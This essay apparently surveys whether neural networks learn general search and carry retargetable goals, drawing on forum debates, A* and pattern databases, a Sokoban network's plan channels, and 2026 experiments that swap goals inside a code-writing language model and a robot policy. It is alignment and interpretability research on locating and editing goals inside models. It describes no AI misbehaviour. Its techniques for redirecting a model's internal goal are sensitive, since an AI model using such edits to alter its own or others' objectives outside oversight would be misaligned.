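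Another commenter cited Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with heuristics for judging who is likely to win. If its goal became having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, neither those heuristics nor its tables of solved endgames would help. The commenter expected specialized heuristics to speed up search so much that general algorithms could not compete. A third participant replied that the AI systems people worry about generalize well, so they are near the general end of the range.

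Pattern databases suggest that both sides could be right, under different training conditions. Building a table for the 15-puzzle is worth the computation only if many instances share one goal. By analogy, training with one fixed goal should favor goal-specific knowledge, and training with many goals should favor mechanisms that accept the goal as input. The analogy is limited because training does not weigh computation against benefits as a programmer does. Accepting many goals need not make solutions much longer, however, since DeepCubeAg's solutions for the Rubik's Cube were nearly as short as those of DeepCubeA, which was built for one goal.

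Ivan Vendrov questioned the step about compactness in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), published shortly before Wentworth's argument. Human programmers like short programs, and search is often the shortest program that solves a problem. Gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, instead selects for the best approximate solution within a fixed amount of computation. Vendrov's example is a limit of 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory. Search would use some of these resources, leaving less for a better policy. Vendrov made an exception for environments with few regularities, such as randomized mazes, where there may be no method that takes less computation than search.

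After reading Wentworth's post, Vendrov wrote that general methods for generating heuristics were a strong argument for search like A*, which he now considered substantially more likely. He still had two objections.

The first concerned compactness. Training often includes a penalty on large weights, and Vendrov argued that this penalty, not a preference for short descriptions, explains why large networks generalize. He also doubted that networks have many spare parameters, because developers should then be able to compress GPT-3, a language model from 2020, by a factor of 10 to 100, and he put the practical limit at about 2. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a factor of 2 would already leave half of the directions in parameter space free. A free direction may also combine many parameters, he said, in which case nobody can exploit it by deleting individual ones. He also had hints from unpublished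 mathematics that small weights and short descriptions might be nearly equivalent requirements. Vendrov said such a result would matter a great deal to his view, so this part of the disagreement depended on an open mathematical question.

Vendrov's other objection was that the benefit of search calling itself applies only to recurrent networks, which run the same weights repeatedly. The transformer, the design behind most language models, is not recurrent. *Searching for Search* (2022), written at the AI safety company Conjecture, explains the consequence. Information in a transformer moves only upward through a fixed number of layers, so a subroutine that the network needs at several stages has to be learned separately for each one. (The objection is weaker for a language model that writes out its reasoning, because the model reads its own earlier text and runs all its layers again for every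 new word.)

A network trained on Sokoban meets Vendrov's conditions for expecting search, since it is recurrent and no efficient strategy for Sokoban is known. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that the network stores the future moves of the boxes and the agent in 59 channels, which are grids with one number per square of the board. The network extends these plans forward from the boxes and backward from the target squares, and removes the last steps when a plan runs into an obstacle. Erasing the memory of the 59 channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

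### What counts as search

Part of the disagreement is about what "search" means. Vendrov counts a process as search to the extent that it evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best one. Wentworth's definition covers any process that solves a broad range of problems, however it works internally. Oliver Sourbut thought this too broad because it seems to include matrix inversion, which solves a class of data-fitting problems without comparing alternatives. He would reserve the term for algorithms that propose options and weigh them. Another critic said the definition even covers lookup tables. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems.

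The simple Blocksworld strategy shows why the definition of search matters. It accepts any arrangement of towers as its goal and returns a valid plan, but never compares plans. Its goal is exchangeable within Blocksworld, which is the property Wentworth cares about, but neither Vendrov nor Sourbut would call it search.

The distinction between a heuristic and a stored solution is also unclear. Wentworth treats caching solutions to common subproblems as a separate technique, which speeds up a search but mostly does not guide it. Bushnaq objected that relaxation and caching both replace a hard problem with a related one that is easy to solve, either because it has fewer constraints or because the answer is already known. Pattern databases support his objection, because each entry is the cached solution cost of a simplified problem, and the search uses it to decide where to go next.

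*Searching for Search* adds that researchers may not know what to look for. People often plan by considering constraints rather than complete plans. A chess player may look for threats, for example, since any good plan has to deal with them. A network that worked this way might never represent a candidate plan, so an experiment that looks for candidate plans would miss its planning. Researchers often train a probe, a small model that predicts a particular feature from a network's activations. The probe may miss a feature that the network contains in a form the probe can't read, or find one that the network doesn't use.

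### Changing the goal as a test

A system is retargetable if it pursues a new goal when only its goal specification is changed. This property suggests a test that does not depend on any definition of search. The tester changes the goal in one place, leaves everything else alone, and observes whether the system pursues the new goal.

| System | What the tester changes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
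| A* with a fixed table | The goal test | It reaches the new goal, often slowly |
| A* with a generator | The goal in the task description | It reaches the new goal with a heuristic made for it |
| Goal-conditioned network, used greedily | The goal input | It reaches the new goal if its values are good enough for that goal |
| Fixed-goal policy | The goal test | It heads for the old goal and reaches the new one only if that lies on the way |

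(The first two rows assume a finite state space, a reachable goal, no infinite values that wrongly rule out the way to it, and enough time.)

The result also depends on whether the tester changes the goal everywhere it is used. If the tester changes only the goal test in the second system, while the generator still receives the old goal, the search behaves like A* with an outdated table. It may also fail to reach the new goal, because FF can wrongly rule out states on the way there.

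Passing the test does not prove that a system searches. In the corridor, the rule "step toward the goal cell" works for every goal and needs only one comparison. The R-GNN's greedy policy for Blocksworld also reached goals that were not in its training data, without any search outside the network.

Slow success does not rule out search, since A* with an outdated table also succeeds slowly. In a large state space, such a search might exceed any practical time limit, and a tester would record a failure even though the system does nothing but search. A quicker failure would not rule out search either, because a policy could run a complete A* search inside its weights with the goal test built in. Changing a goal test outside the network would not affect that search.

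An agent can also miss a goal because it is wrong about its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes this point about agents navigating a grid. An agent that fails to arrive may still be acting sensibly given the map it believes in, so the paper reads that map from the agent's internal activations and judges the actions against it.

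To make the test more informative, a tester can also watch which states an ordinary planner expands. A search with an outdated heuristic explores the region around the old goal before moving on to the new one, while a fixed-goal policy never moves on. With a network, the tester can usually see only the final action, but can vary how long the network computes. The type of Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied solves 4.7% more levels when it receives the first observation ten times before acting. Extra time should help a search and would not help a rule that has already produced its answer, but it could also help a network that gradually improves an answer without comparing alternatives.

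Nathan Helm-Burger suggested in a comment on Wentworth's post that a test should show whether an agent can generate new heuristics or only reuses a few. Holding out whole domains from training comes close to such a test. FF produces a heuristic for any domain it can read, whereas GADAR had only limited success in domains it had not trained on.

### Goals and models without a place of their own

All the planners in the comparison receive a symbolic goal separate from the state. The R-GNN has separate predicates for goal facts, so a tester can replace on_G(b1, b2) with on_G(b2, b3) without changing anything else. The planners also receive a model, either a description of the actions or a program that applies them. A network trained on images or text may have no separate place for the goal or the model.

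*Searching for Search* observes that the form of the goal is known for search algorithms that people wrote, but not for learned search. In route finding with A*, the goal is a coordinate that the heuristic uses. In Monte Carlo tree search, a method common in game programs, it is a function that evaluates positions. The goals in Wentworth's proposal, such as the user's intention, are also much harder to write down than a set of facts, and no program can check whether a state satisfies them.

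The Sokoban network separates the two things to some extent. Some of its channels mainly mark the target squares, and the weights that extend a plan record how each move changes a position, which is part of a model of the game. Even here, "the goal" has two layers. The target squares are in different places in every level, so a new level already gives the network new ones. But the rule that boxes belong on target squares never changes, and the network has no input for it. Making the network push boxes into corners instead would probably require changes to the weights that start and extend its plans. (This follows from the description of the network and is not a reported experiment.)

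### Two experiments with a changed goal

Two experiments from 2026 each changed the goal inside a trained network without changing its written instructions. Both networks carry out multi-step tasks, though neither is a planner in the sense used in the earlier sections.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model that writes computer code. Each prompt listed two to four subtasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes, for the model to program in order. The researchers took two prompts with the same first two subtasks, both already finished, but different third subtasks. While the model ran on one prompt, they made 250 of its attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier text, read the other prompt's task list instead. In about 94% of cases, the model then programmed the other prompt's third subtask, even when the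 two prompts used different programming languages.

The swap had to stay in place for every word the model wrote afterwards. Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model frequently rereads the task list, compares it with the code written so far, and selects what is still missing, rather than forming a goal once and carrying it forward. As a check, they replaced the part of the heads' input that determines what to look for with the same part from a run in which one more subtask was complete. The model then skipped that subtask in about 57% of cases, compared with about 3% with random heads. They call this weaker result a sign that they have not found the whole mechanism.

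A programmer can change the goal of A* by overwriting one variable, but this model seems to have several routes to its goal. Cutting off 122 of the heads from the task list hardly affected its work, because other heads compensated, and only cutting off the larger set of 250 did serious damage. Someone who replaced the goal on too few routes might therefore see no change and wrongly conclude that the goal was somewhere else. The experiment does not show whether the model searches, since picking the next unfinished item from a list doesn't require comparing plans.

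*Editing the Goal* (Perales Valdes and Garg, 2026) studies π0.5, a network that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. In one simulated scene, the instruction was to pick up the bowl on the stove and put it on a plate. Without changing the text, the researchers replaced the network's internal features for the word "stove" with those for "wooden cabinet". The robot took the bowl from the cabinet in all 20 runs, and swapping in random features never had this effect. The reverse change, from cabinet to stove, worked in 8 of 20 runs with the same settings. Across all scenes and settings, when the robot did not complete the new task, it completed the old one 89% of the time, much as a fixed-goal policy would.

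The researchers had to choose their scenes carefully because robot policies of this kind often ignore their instructions. On one set of ten tasks, the network succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts with no instruction, so a high success rate on familiar tasks is poor evidence that a network uses the goal it receives. The network also already performed the new goals almost perfectly when instructed to, so swapping in a new goal selected a known behavior and did not test whether the network could plan for an unfamiliar goal.

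Perales Valdes and Garg also measured how deep in the network an edit still works. Replacing the goal word redirected the robot up to layer 6 of 17 when the goal was a location, but only up to layer 2 when it was an object. When they also replaced the network's internal representation of the camera images, the edit worked up to layer 13. By the middle layers, information about the goal had evidently spread from the word to the representation of the scene, so editing the word alone no longer redirected the robot.
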